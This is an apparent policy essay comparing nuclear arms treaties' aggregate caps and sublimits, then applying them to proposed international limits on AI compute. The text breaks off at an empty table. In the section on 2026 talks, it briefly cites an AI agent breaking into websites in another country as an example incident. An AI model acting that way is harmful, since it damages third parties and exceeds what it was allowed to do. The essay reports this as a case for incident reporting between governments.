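Some critics of New START had expected Russia to use its new freedom much more aggressively. Ford (2010), in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, pointed out that the treaty limited launchers but not spare missiles, so Russia could send its trucks out with any number of reloads. Like the Heritage Foundation, he also saw a gap in the treaty for missiles launched from railway cars, but in the 2026 inventory all of Russia's mobile ICBMs are on trucks. A large stock of spare missiles would have been hard to hide while Russia was still announcing each missile that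 left the factory. Outsiders have had less information since Russia suspended the treaty in 2023.

### The SS-18 and its successor

Russia still has some of the heavy missiles that worried American governments in the 1980s. It had 104 SS-18s counted under START I in July 2009 and has about 40 now. Kristensen and colleagues think that each carries about five warheads instead of ten, so that Russia's whole strategic force fits under New START's limit. START I would have counted ten warheads on each missile, or about 400 in total.

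Once START I's ban on new types of heavy ICBM ended, Russia was also free to develop the RS-28 Sarmat to replace the SS-18. The Sarmat will probably carry up to ten warheads as well.

Russia planned to deploy the Sarmat missile in 2018, but it did not fly successfully until April 2022. A test in February 2023 probably failed, according to American officials, and one in September 2024 badly damaged the launch silo. On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a successful flight from Plesetsk, in the north of the country, to a test range about 5,700 kilometres away. It was the first known success in four years.

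Russian officials have been a less reliable source on the Sarmat's progress than satellite photographs. The head of the design bureau said in November 2022 that the missile was already in serial production, and a year later the state news agency TASS reported that the first regiment was on "experimental combat duty". Kristensen and colleagues assessed that, as of March 2026, the first regiment had emptied its six silos and workers were well advanced in rebuilding them, but no Sarmat was in place. If Russia replaces all its SS-18s, it could deploy up to 46 Sarmats with as many as 460 warheads.

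For more than sixteen years, no treaty has barred Russia from deploying a new heavy missile, but it had not deployed one by March 2026 because of problems at its factories and failed tests.

### One warhead in each American silo

The Obama administration announced in April 2010 that every Minuteman III, a missile built to carry three warheads, would carry only one. It argued that this would reduce the incentive for either side to strike first. The Air Force finished the work in 2014.

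New START did not limit the number of warheads on any one missile. Washington could have put three warheads on some Minutemen and offset the increase by removing warheads from its submarines. Press reports nonetheless often attribute the Minuteman's single warhead to the treaty. For example, il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, an Italian newspaper article of February 2026, states that the Minutemen carry one warhead to comply with New START.

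The United States preferred to put its warheads on submarines. The Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines have 20 usable launch tubes each, and a Trident missile can carry eight warheads but usually carries four or five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Loading the missiles to about half their capacity lets the United States spread its warheads over more submarines and leaves room to add more.

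The United States has a lot of room to add warheads to its missiles. In its January 2023 figures, the Swedish research institute SIPRI assigned 800 warheads to the 400 Minutemen, because half of those missiles can still carry three each. It assigned 1,920 to the Tridents, about twice the number deployed. Including bombers, SIPRI counted 3,508 warheads for American strategic forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026) lists 1,670 strategic warheads as deployed.

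Russia has less in reserve than the United States. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a 2023 estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent, but their 2026 figure of about 810 strategic warheads in storage would allow a 45 percent increase. They expect Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, while fully loading its submarines would take months and its ICBMs several years.

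### Are the missiles less dangerous now?

In 1987, 200 SS-18s could have aimed two warheads at every American silo. Today that would take 800 of the 892 warheads deployed on Russian ICBMs. If each warhead again had a 70 percent chance of destroying its silo, the attack would destroy about 364 of the 400 Minutemen. Russia would have used more than two warheads for each American warhead it destroyed, and the warheads on American submarines at sea would survive. The same attack in 1987 would have used 2,000 warheads and destroyed about 2,100.

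The Sarmat would not change this very much. Forty-six Sarmats with ten warheads each could send one warhead to every Minuteman and a second to 60 of them. About 107 Minutemen would survive, so Russia would have used 460 warheads to destroy about 293 missiles. The exchange still looks good for the attacker when counted in missiles, but a country under a ceiling on warheads has to ration its warheads.

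Most of this improvement came from the American decision to put one warhead on each Minuteman. Lower totals helped too, because Russia has few warheads to spare.

A lower warhead total does not make Russia's heavy missiles less tempting targets when they are fully loaded, and it can increase the share of the force that depends on a few silos. The SS-18s held 27 percent of Soviet strategic warheads in 1987. If Russia fully loaded 46 Sarmats and kept to 1,550 warheads, the Sarmats would hold 30 percent. A Russian leader who believed an attack was coming would then have about as much reason to fire them early as a Soviet leader had with the SS-18s.

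Russia still keeps about 11 percent of its deployed warheads on half-loaded SS-18s. All its silos together hold 19 percent, down from 75 percent in 1980. On this measure, Russia now has the kind of force that American negotiators wanted in the 1980s, and it reached that point without START I's ceilings on heavy or mobile missiles.

Putting three warheads on each truck weakens the case for mobile missiles somewhat. A launcher parked in its garrison is much easier to destroy than a silo, and one warhead could destroy several together. A surprise attack on a garrison would therefore destroy three times as many warheads as when Russia's trucks carried the single-warhead SS-25. Russian commanders would have more reason to move the trucks out early in a crisis. An American president might misread that, but it is still less dangerous than firing early.

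START I's sublimits would not have prevented any of this had they survived as written. Russia has 558 warheads on mobile missiles against a ceiling of 1,100, and even 460 on Sarmats would be far below the heavy-missile ceiling of 1,540. If New START's negotiators had reduced the sublimits in proportion to the total, the limits would have been about 398 warheads on heavy missiles and 284 on mobile ones. Russia's current SS-18s would fit within the first limit, but a full set of Sarmats would not, and the mobile force would be nearly twice the second. The sublimit on mobile missiles would therefore have had the greatest effect, although by 2010 both governments thought those missiles made the balance more stable.

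The ban on new heavy types and the rules on converting missiles would have mattered more than any of these numbers, because they would have ruled out the Sarmat and perhaps the RS-24.

### After February 2026

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, and to decide in 2027 whether to continue. The United States rejected the offer after the expiry, and Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw called the treaty a "bad deal". Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, defended the refusal in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, objecting that Putin had offered no verification and that Russia had blocked inspections in 2022, even before it suspended the treaty.

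The two countries may also have had an informal arrangement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, discussed an Axios report that American and Russian envoys meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed not to exceed the limits for six months while they talked about a new treaty. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, thought that without verification or agreed definitions "Russia can basically do whatever it wants", and suspected that the United States could too. The six months would have ended in August. By April, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Russia's public position was that it would observe the old limits as long as the United States did.

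The United States has talked more openly about adding warheads. In February the Air Force's Global Strike Command said it was ready, if ordered, to go back to putting several warheads on Minuteman missiles and to restore the nuclear role of all its B-52 bombers. Thirty of the 76 B-52s are equipped only for conventional missions, and converting them back means replacing some wiring and the switches for the nuclear codes. The Minutemen would take longer because they would need new platforms to hold more than one warhead. Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*, a Bulgarian news report from that month, noted that Congress had authorised the B-52 conversions but had set no budget or deadline, and that the government had made no official decision to enlarge its forces.

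The Navy could act with less publicity. To meet New START's limits, it had disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each submarine, a change Lewis thinks is fairly reversible. Reopening all 56 disabled tubes would make room for up to 448 warheads. Lewis also expected submarines to start leaving port with more warheads on the missiles they already carried, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

In the spring, Kristensen and colleagues already listed the United States, France and Britain among the countries that had decided to increase their arsenals, but their count of deployed American strategic warheads in February was still 1,670.

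American strategists disagree about how many deployed warheads the United States needs. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* recommends roughly 2,400 in the near term, about 730 more than now, and argues that the attributes of the force matter as much as its size. Loading Minuteman missiles to the capacity SIPRI gives would add 400 warheads, and putting one or two more on each Trident would supply the rest. Opponents reply that Russia and China would respond to any increase, or that there is time to wait. Some also cite a 2013 Obama administration assessment that the United States could manage with up to a third fewer warheads.

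### What a new treaty might limit

President Donald Trump has said that he wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China. In his first term, his administration proposed a treaty covering all American, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration objected to New START mainly because Russia was developing new kinds of strategic weapons that the treaty would not count, and because the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues now put at about 1,794 warheads.

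Both complaints are about what the total leaves out, not how Russia divides its ICBM warheads between silos and trucks. The American proposals do not bring back ceilings on heavy or mobile missiles. A single ceiling on all warheads would extend the freedom to mix, since each country could also choose how to divide its allowance between long-range and short-range weapons, and between missiles and storage. It would remove one advantage of a large reserve, because stored warheads would count the same as loaded ones, but it would not specifically limit heavy missiles that carry ten warheads. Inspectors would also have to count stored warheads, which no treaty between the two countries has required.

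China is the larger obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists estimates its stockpile at 620 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia, so China has little reason to accept a limit that leaves the other two with several times as many. In November 2026 Trump said that China had replied to his requests by asking whether the United States would cut its own arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he said was hard for him to do.

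He was speaking on the morning of a meeting with Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* confirms that the three presidents met. Their joint statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". It contains no number, no date and no step towards limiting arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) identifies one possible opening in Xi's own remarks, which did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

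## Did simpler limits make further cuts easier?

The United States and Russia have not agreed on a lower limit since New START, although Pifer expected in 2010 that the treaty would prepare the way for deeper cuts because its framework could accommodate lower numbers. Lowering three totals sounds easier than renegotiating a separate ceiling for each kind of missile. The two governments have had many other disputes since then, so a fairer test is to compare New START with the four strategic arms treaties signed before it.

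### Five treaties compared

| | SALT II | START I | START II | SORT | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublimits on kinds of weapon | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of talks | 6½ years | 9 years | under 2 years | 4 months | 1 year |
| From main numbers to signature | 4 years 7 months | 4 years 9 months | 6½ months | 6 months | 9 months |
| From signature to entry into force | never | 40 months | never | 12 months | 10 months |
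| American warheads | no limit | 10,563 (1990) to 5,916 (2009) | never applied | down about two thirds, to 2,126 (2009) | 1,800 (2011) to 1,420 (2022) |
| Soviet or Russian warheads | no limit | 10,271 (1990) to 3,897 (2009) | never applied | 2,600–2,700 (2009, estimate) | 1,537 (2011) to 1,549 (2022) |

The 1990 warhead figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996). Each treaty counted warheads differently, so the figures can be compared within a column but not between columns. START I's figures also overstate the forces deployed in 2009, for example by including empty silos.

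The third row counts time from when the two sides settled or announced their main numbers. For SALT II that was the Vladivostok meeting of November 1974, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes as a major breakthrough. For START I it was Reykjavik, for START II the agreement of June 1992, for SORT Bush's announcement of November 2001, and for New START the ranges of July 2009.

The number of sublimits is a poor guide to how strict a treaty was. SALT II had three, but they capped launchers rather than warheads. The treaty allowed 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs and up to 14 warheads on each submarine missile, so a country that put all its MIRVs at sea could have had 16,800 warheads on those missiles alone. START II also had three sublimits, but two of them were set at zero.

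### The case for a single number

Donald Rumsfeld (2002) argued for simplicity in *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee regarding the Moscow Treaty*. He showed the senators START I, which ran to 700 pages and took nine years to negotiate, and then SORT, which ran to three pages and took about six months. He said that if the administration had negotiated in the old way, it would still be negotiating.

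He argued that the two countries differed in too many ways. Russia could still build new warheads and missiles, while the United States had not made a warhead for a decade. Russia was close enough to some hostile states to deter them with short-range weapons, and the United States was not. The United States had a bigger economy and better conventional weapons. In a traditional negotiation, each side would have sought compensation for these differences, and negotiators would have had to decide how many short-range weapons were worth one intercontinental missile. Nitze and Akhromeyev had a dispute of this kind in 1987 over a ceiling of 3,300 warheads. With a single total, each government could make its own decisions about its forces.

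A single total also spared both countries from rebuilding their forces. The United States could keep most of the missiles and submarines planned under START II and put fewer warheads on them. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia would have 2,064 warheads if it built 30 new missiles a year with three warheads each, and 1,624 if it built only ten a year with one warhead each. Both totals were below SORT's limit of 2,200.

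Simplicity also seems to have helped SORT in the legislatures, because the treaty required little of either country and so left opponents little to attack. Republican senators liked it because it left American forces flexible, and Democrats liked it because it kept arms control going and might lead to deeper cuts. In Russia, the leader of the Communist Party called the treaty a betrayal, but most members of parliament who commented praised Putin for getting a binding agreement.

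Rumsfeld also argued that long negotiations delay cuts, because each side keeps thousands of weapons it does not need so that it can trade them away. This argument is harder to assess. That may well have happened before 1991, but once START I was in force, its detailed limits did not delay cuts. By October 1996, according to the magazine, the United States had 1,607 delivery vehicles, and Russia and the other post-Soviet states had 1,760. Both were already below the interim ceiling of 1,900 that START I set for December 1999.

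### START II was quick too

START II suggests that sublimits were not what made negotiations slow. Its sublimits banned the missiles Russia relied on most and halved the number of warheads the United States planned to keep on submarines. The two governments still signed it six and a half months after agreeing on its main terms, about as quickly as SORT and faster than New START.

A zero may be easier to negotiate than a number like 1,540, since nobody has to work out how to count what remains. U.S.-Russian relations were also unusually good in 1992. But they were good in 2002 as well, so it's hard to credit simplicity for SORT's speed while attributing START II's to good relations.

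START I's nine years of negotiation also had several causes. Talks stopped for more than a year over American missiles in Europe. The Washington summit of December 1987 settled most of the main ceilings, but the two sides needed another 43 months to finish. They spent some of that time on sublimits, including the one on mobile missiles, and the rest on inspections, sea-launched cruise missiles and other problems that would have come up under a single total too.

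After START II was signed, the U.S. Senate took three years to approve it and the Duma took seven. In October 1996 the American defense secretary, William Perry, made what one magazine called an unprecedented appeal to the Duma to ratify it. The Duma's formal condition concerned missile defence, which mattered more to Russia as its force shrank. An official analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists said that the treaty banned the most destabilising weapons while letting the United States keep a "stabilizing sea-based force". Russian opponents could have objected that these terms favoured the United States.

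### The long treaty behind the short ones

START II, SORT and New START could be written quickly partly because START I already existed. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, START II built on START I, so its negotiators did not have to invent most of the definitions, counting methods and inspections they needed.

SORT relied even more on START I. In a declaration signed on the same day, Bush and Putin said that START I's provisions would provide the "foundation" for confidence and transparency in further reductions. The Senate required the president to report each year on what START I's inspections had revealed about SORT and whether the inspections would continue after December 2009. Rumsfeld's comparison of SORT's three pages with START I's 700 was therefore misleading, because governments were using START I's provisions to monitor SORT.

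SORT outlived START I by only 14 months. Rumsfeld, who saw no need for detailed verification, hoped that the United States and Russia would one day be like the United States and Britain, which both have nuclear weapons but don't negotiate over them, though that is an argument for having no treaty at all. When START I's inspections were about to end, Russia and the new American administration both wanted a detailed system again.

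According to Pifer, New START's negotiators started from START I's inspections and removed what they no longer needed. Checking the new treaty's simple limits was still complicated. The Arms Control Association's *Threat Assessment Brief* said that the treaty had dropped some of START I's elaborate provisions against cheating, but that its inspections were the most intrusive ever negotiated for active nuclear forces.

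The American negotiators also relied on a forecast. Pifer explained that they saw no reason to use bargaining power on heavy missiles, because the SS-18s were wearing out and the factory that had built them was now in Ukraine. He expected Russia to "get out of the heavy-ICBM business". Instead, Russia developed the Sarmat. It had not deployed one by March 2026, so relying on the forecast has done the United States little harm so far, but a ceiling on heavy missiles would have guarded against the forecast being wrong.

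### Cuts that were coming anyway

Rumsfeld weakened his own case for SORT as a way to reduce weapons when he told senators, "We would have made these cuts regardless of what Russia did with its arsenal." He said the treaty resulted from each side's decision to cut rather than causing it. Ford, who had worked in the same administration, took the same view of treaties in general and wrote in 2010, "Treaties don't really drive numbers down." He thought they record decisions that governments are already willing to make.

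New START's figures mostly support his view. Russia started below the limit and ended with 12 more warheads than it started with. The United States removed 450 warheads by 2018, but the limit required it to remove only 250. The limit did bring Russia back down from the 1,643 warheads it had in 2014, and a limit that prevents an increase is worth having even if it doesn't produce a cut.

START II gives the clearest evidence of what a limit on total warheads can do without sublimits. Although the treaty never took effect, both countries had fewer than 3,500 deployed warheads by 2009. Old missiles had worn out, money was short in Russia, and neither government thought it needed so many warheads. But Russia still had 224 SS-18 and SS-19 missiles with multiple warheads, which START II would have banned or reduced to a single warhead each.

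START I's cut in heavy missiles supports the same conclusion. Gorbachev agreed to halve the SS-18s only as part of a larger bargain. Moscow might have retired some of them anyway, but the Americans had to negotiate to be sure of it. By contrast, Bush and Putin had both announced SORT's reductions before the talks began.

The best chance for further cuts under New START's simpler limits came three years after the treaty was signed. In Berlin on 19 June 2013, President Obama offered to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third below New START's limit, to as few as 1,033, if Russia did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama seeks further cuts to U.S., Russia nuclear arsenals* (2013). Russia would negotiate only if other nuclear powers took part and the talks covered missile defence and precision weapons, according to *Russia and President Obama's disarmament initiative*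 (Menkiszak and Wilk, 2013), and no agreement followed.

Brookings' *Moscow Should Stop Stonewalling on Arms Cuts* called the demand to include other countries premature because the United States and Russia still had more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. Russia's conditions, whether sincere or not, did not concern how either side divided its warheads. The negotiators could have reused New START's definitions and inspections and changed the numbers. A simple treaty saves time in negotiating what it covers without resolving disputes about issues it leaves out.

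*A Case for Unilateral US Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised Obama for making a one-third cut in warheads depend on Russian agreement when he had said that the United States could deter its enemies with the smaller arsenal.

### Do small arsenals need sublimits?

Powell told the Senate in 2002 that low numbers had made sublimits unnecessary. The Pentagon came close to supporting him in a 2012 report to Congress, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *DOD*. It defined stability as each side's ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after the other had tried to disarm it. It concluded that, by this standard, Russia could go well above New START's limits with "little to no effects" on American retaliation, mainly because several American submarines are always at sea.

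But this reasoning depends on submarines, not on low totals. American submarines at sea would also have survived a Soviet attack on the silos in 1987, so if they make sublimits unnecessary now, they arguably did then. The report also considered only whether the United States could retaliate. It did not address the danger Biden had raised, that Russian leaders might fire vulnerable missiles early for fear of losing them.

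That danger can grow as totals fall. Suppose Russia deployed ten warheads on each of the 46 Sarmats it has room for, and the United States aimed two warheads at each silo. The table shows how much those missiles would matter under START I's ceiling, New START's ceiling and the lowest figure in Obama's offer. In the last row, Russia instead returns about 40 half-loaded SS-18s to ten warheads each, adding 200 warheads.

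| Ceiling on warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 | 1,033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Russia's warheads on 46 Sarmats | 8% | 30% | 45% |
| Share of American warheads needed to attack them | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| 200 added warheads, as a share of the ceiling | 3% | 13% | 19% |

In every column, 92 American warheads threaten 460 Russian ones. But with a total of 1,033 warheads, Russia would have almost half its force in 46 silos, so its leaders would have much more reason to worry about a radar warning.

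If the United States also cut its 400 Minutemen by a third, it would have about 267, and the Sarmats could aim two warheads at each of 230 silos. At the 70 percent chance of success used earlier, they would destroy about 209. With one warhead in each American silo, Russia would have used 460 of its 1,033 warheads to destroy 209, leaving it worse off. Under those conditions, the danger of a few heavy missiles comes more from the pressure they put on their owner than from the damage they could do.

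Spare room for warheads on missiles also matters more at low totals. The Heritage Foundation argued in 2010 that cheating gives a country more leverage as forces shrink, and the last row of the table shows why. Pifer estimated that the United States could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months. He counted this as a safeguard against Russian cheating, but a Russian planner would see it as a threat.

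A simple treaty can also allow weapons that a detailed one would have banned. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that START I prohibited ballistic missiles launched from aircraft and New START did not. New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead was justified by how slowly bombers reach their targets, and that justification would not hold for an aircraft carrying a ballistic missile.

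Sublimits can therefore still be necessary when totals are low. At New START's level, the United States could manage without a ceiling on heavy missiles because it had submarines at sea and single warheads in its silos. At 1,000 warheads or fewer, such a ceiling would be worth some negotiating effort, as would a tighter limit on launchers or throw-weight. A simple ceiling on missiles with more than, say, three warheads would address most of the problem.

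### Signing, ratifying and cutting

The treaties show that two governments can sign a single ceiling within about a year if both already plan to reduce and an earlier treaty supplies the definitions and the means of checking compliance. They do not show that simple limits are always easier to sign, because the United States and Russia signed START II, with its strict sublimits, just as fast in similar conditions. In 2013 the definitions were ready, but a simple limit did not help because Russia did not want to reduce on the terms offered.

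The simpler treaties have a better ratification record. SORT and New START both entered into force within about a year of signature, while two of the three treaties with sublimits never did. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed the third, START I, so the difference is smaller than it looks. New START also received only six votes more than the two thirds it needed in the Senate, even though it had no sublimits to object to. Still, a ban on the missiles one country prefers gives its legislators a reason to object, and START II's years in the Duma suggest that this affects ratification.

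The evidence suggests that the detailed treaties called for larger cuts than the simpler ones. START I required the Soviet Union to destroy half its heavy missiles, and START II would have eliminated Russia's ICBMs with multiple warheads, which Russia later chose to keep. The United States eventually made roughly the cuts START II would have required of it, though it was not bound to. SORT mainly recorded existing plans. The clearest reduction that a simple limit forced on Russia was the removal of about 93 warheads between 2014 and 2018.

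## What would an aggregate cap and sublimits look like for computing power?

The United States and Russia limited what each country had on a given day, such as launchers or the warheads on its missiles. A cap on each country's AI chips would work the same way. A cap on the FLOP those chips perform in a year has no nuclear counterpart, because a country can use a chip continuously but uses a warhead only when it fires it.

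### Chips or FLOP

Suppose a country owns 100,000 AI chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is close to the 9.89 × 10¹⁴ of Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a yardstick. Chips rarely reach their top speed because they wait for data from memory and from one another, so assume they average 40 percent of it. Together they then perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A training run that occupied all the chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over a full year the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷.

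Suppose a treaty allows each country 10²⁷ FLOP a year and sets no other limit. A country could use its allowance for one enormous training run or for many small ones.

| Size of one run (FLOP) | Runs a year within 10²⁷ | Chips needed to finish one run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1 | 320,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 100 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 320 |

It could also skip training and spend everything on running finished models (inference). This is freedom to mix in the form SORT gave it.

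A ceiling of about 80,000 chips would have nearly the same effect, as long as the chips kept running at 40 percent utilization. If engineers raised that to 60 percent, the country would get 50 percent more computation from the same chips. A ceiling on FLOP would prevent this, but a country with a million chips could comply by keeping most of them idle. If it then switched them all on, it would use its whole annual allowance in 29 days. An aggregate limit on FLOP would therefore probably need an aggregate limit on chips as well, just as New START's warhead limit needed the limit of 800 launchers and bombers.

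### Limits inside the total

A per-run ceiling is the simplest sublimit. With a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, the country in the example could do a hundred runs of that size but not combine them into one larger run.

A limit on cluster size, the number of chips connected to work together, would restrain large runs less directly, because developers could run the chips for longer. Under a 3,200-chip limit, a developer could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Its advantage is that inspectors can see hardware more easily than what it has computed.

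Governments might also want a separate ceiling on post-training. Developers first train a model on very large amounts of data (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problems (post-training). A country that could not pre-train a new large model might still make an old one more dangerous through post-training.

Inference matters for a similar reason. Some recent models solve harder problems when they use more computation on each answer, so a cap on training alone would leave developers another way to increase ability. A limit on inference would more naturally apply to speed, in FLOP per second, than to total computation.

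The hardest category to define is AI research done by AI systems, which write code, run experiments and use the results to improve other models. Part of this work is inference and part is training. The same model on the same chips could also write a company's payroll software, so an inspector would have to know the purpose of the work to classify it.

The next table combines some of these ceilings for one country. The numbers are invented, to show how the pieces fit together.

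| Illustrative limits | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All computation on AI chips, per year | 10²⁷ |
| – of which all training, per year | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| – of which any single training run | 10²⁵ |
| – of which post-training of any one model | 10²⁴ |
| – of which research by AI systems, per year | 10²⁶ |

Under these limits the country could carry out forty training runs of the largest permitted size. The limits would reserve at least 60 percent of its allowance for other uses, mainly running models, much as START I reserved 1,100 warheads for bombers. A training run started by an AI research system would count against several limits at once, as a warhead on an SS-18 did under START I.

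The effect of a sublimit depends on how a country already uses its chips. A country that spent a fifth of its computation on training would be unaffected by a training sublimit of 40 percent, while one that spent three fifths would have to reorganise its industry. Nitze and Akhromeyev had the same argument about ICBM warheads in 1987, but they knew roughly how many each side had. AI developers disclose much less. Outsiders often cannot confidently estimate the size of a single training run, let alone how a company splits its chips between final training runs, smaller experiments and serving customers. Negotiators would need to exchange data before they could choose sensible sublimits by use.

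### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Most published proposals limit the size of a training run and contain little about national totals. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

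The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors could refuse. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

The ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is lower than the compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, and the lower limit on post-training is mainly meant to stop anyone from upgrading them much. A training run at the 10²⁴ limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations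 for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

The draft would also require any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can visit. The rule would not cap the size of clusters. The threshold of 16 is based on how long a small cluster would take to break the draft's other rules. At full speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need 730 days to reach 10²⁴. At the 40 percent used above, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

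To stop people from linking several small clusters, the draft counts chips together if they share a site, have fast enough connections or work on the same job. It also limits the total memory on the chips.

Articles IV and V, which set these limits, contain no national total for FLOP or chips, so the draft is the reverse of SORT, which set only a total. A country with 100,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation could in principle carry out more than 1,200 runs of just under 10²⁴ FLOP every year, if the inspectors approved them all. Scher and colleagues cite a closer precedent than SORT, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests.

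The draft's design follows from MIRI's view that one superintelligence would be a catastrophe and that a thousand smaller models would not add up to a superintelligence. A government more worried about another country's overall economic or military advantage from AI would find the draft much too loose.

### Other proposals

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned for limits on advanced AI, proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on the rate at which an AI system can perform inference. He counts connected networks and other software as one system, so a developer could not escape the limit by dividing a model into parts. Both ceilings apply to a system rather than a country, so in nuclear treaty terms they are sublimits.

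*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It calls for new institutions and national laws, and would forbid AIs to improve other AIs. That ban is a sublimit of zero, like START II's ban on ICBMs with several warheads. When a critic called it too onerous, a reply on behalf of the plan said that it covered only systems "found via mathematical optimization" and not code that people had written. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found that way. Even a limit of zero would therefore depend heavily on how AI research was defined.

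*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes several that use layers of per-run ceilings. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve everything above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose a joint laboratory and a level at which all development stops, but they define the levels by risk instead of FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems.

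| Proposal | Main limits | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Runs banned above 10²⁴ and monitored above 10²²; post-training banned above 10²³ | Layered sublimits, no national total |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Cap on computation in one network; cap on inference rate | Two sublimits per system |
| *A Narrow Path* | No AIs improving other AIs | Sublimit of zero |
| Bilge | Joint laboratory only above 10²³; ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Layered sublimits |
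| Miotti and Wasil | Consortium only above 10²⁴ | One sublimit with an exception |

Two official compute thresholds determine which models are regulated, but neither limits the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used 10²⁶ FLOP to identify models to control. Many moderate runs can also add up to a large total. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would pass the European threshold by the end of 2028. Even if each used only 10²⁵ FLOP, together they would use about 1 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

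### Talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have talked more about accidents than about limits. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, rather than comprehensive rules for AI. The governments would have to agree on a threshold for how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other.

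In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said one reason for the caution was that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. At the first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls.

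In the most prominent industry proposal of 2026, which doesn't use FLOP, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories and that checkpoints take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. This comes closer to the real concern than counting operations does. MIRI objects that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate FLOP before they start. Evaluators who test a model repeatedly during training would reduce that problem, though they could still miss an ability.

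MIRI admits that FLOP is only a rough guide to a model's ability, since better data and methods can make a small training run outperform a larger one. Scher and colleagues republished their proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, still noting that the political will for it did not exist.

### Three ways to count

Each of the three nuclear counting methods has an equivalent for computing power, and these would produce very different totals for the same chips. For example, the 100,000 chips discussed earlier might run at 40 percent of full speed for a year, with training making up a quarter of the work.

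| Counting method | Nuclear equivalent | FLOP counted in a year |
|---|---|---|
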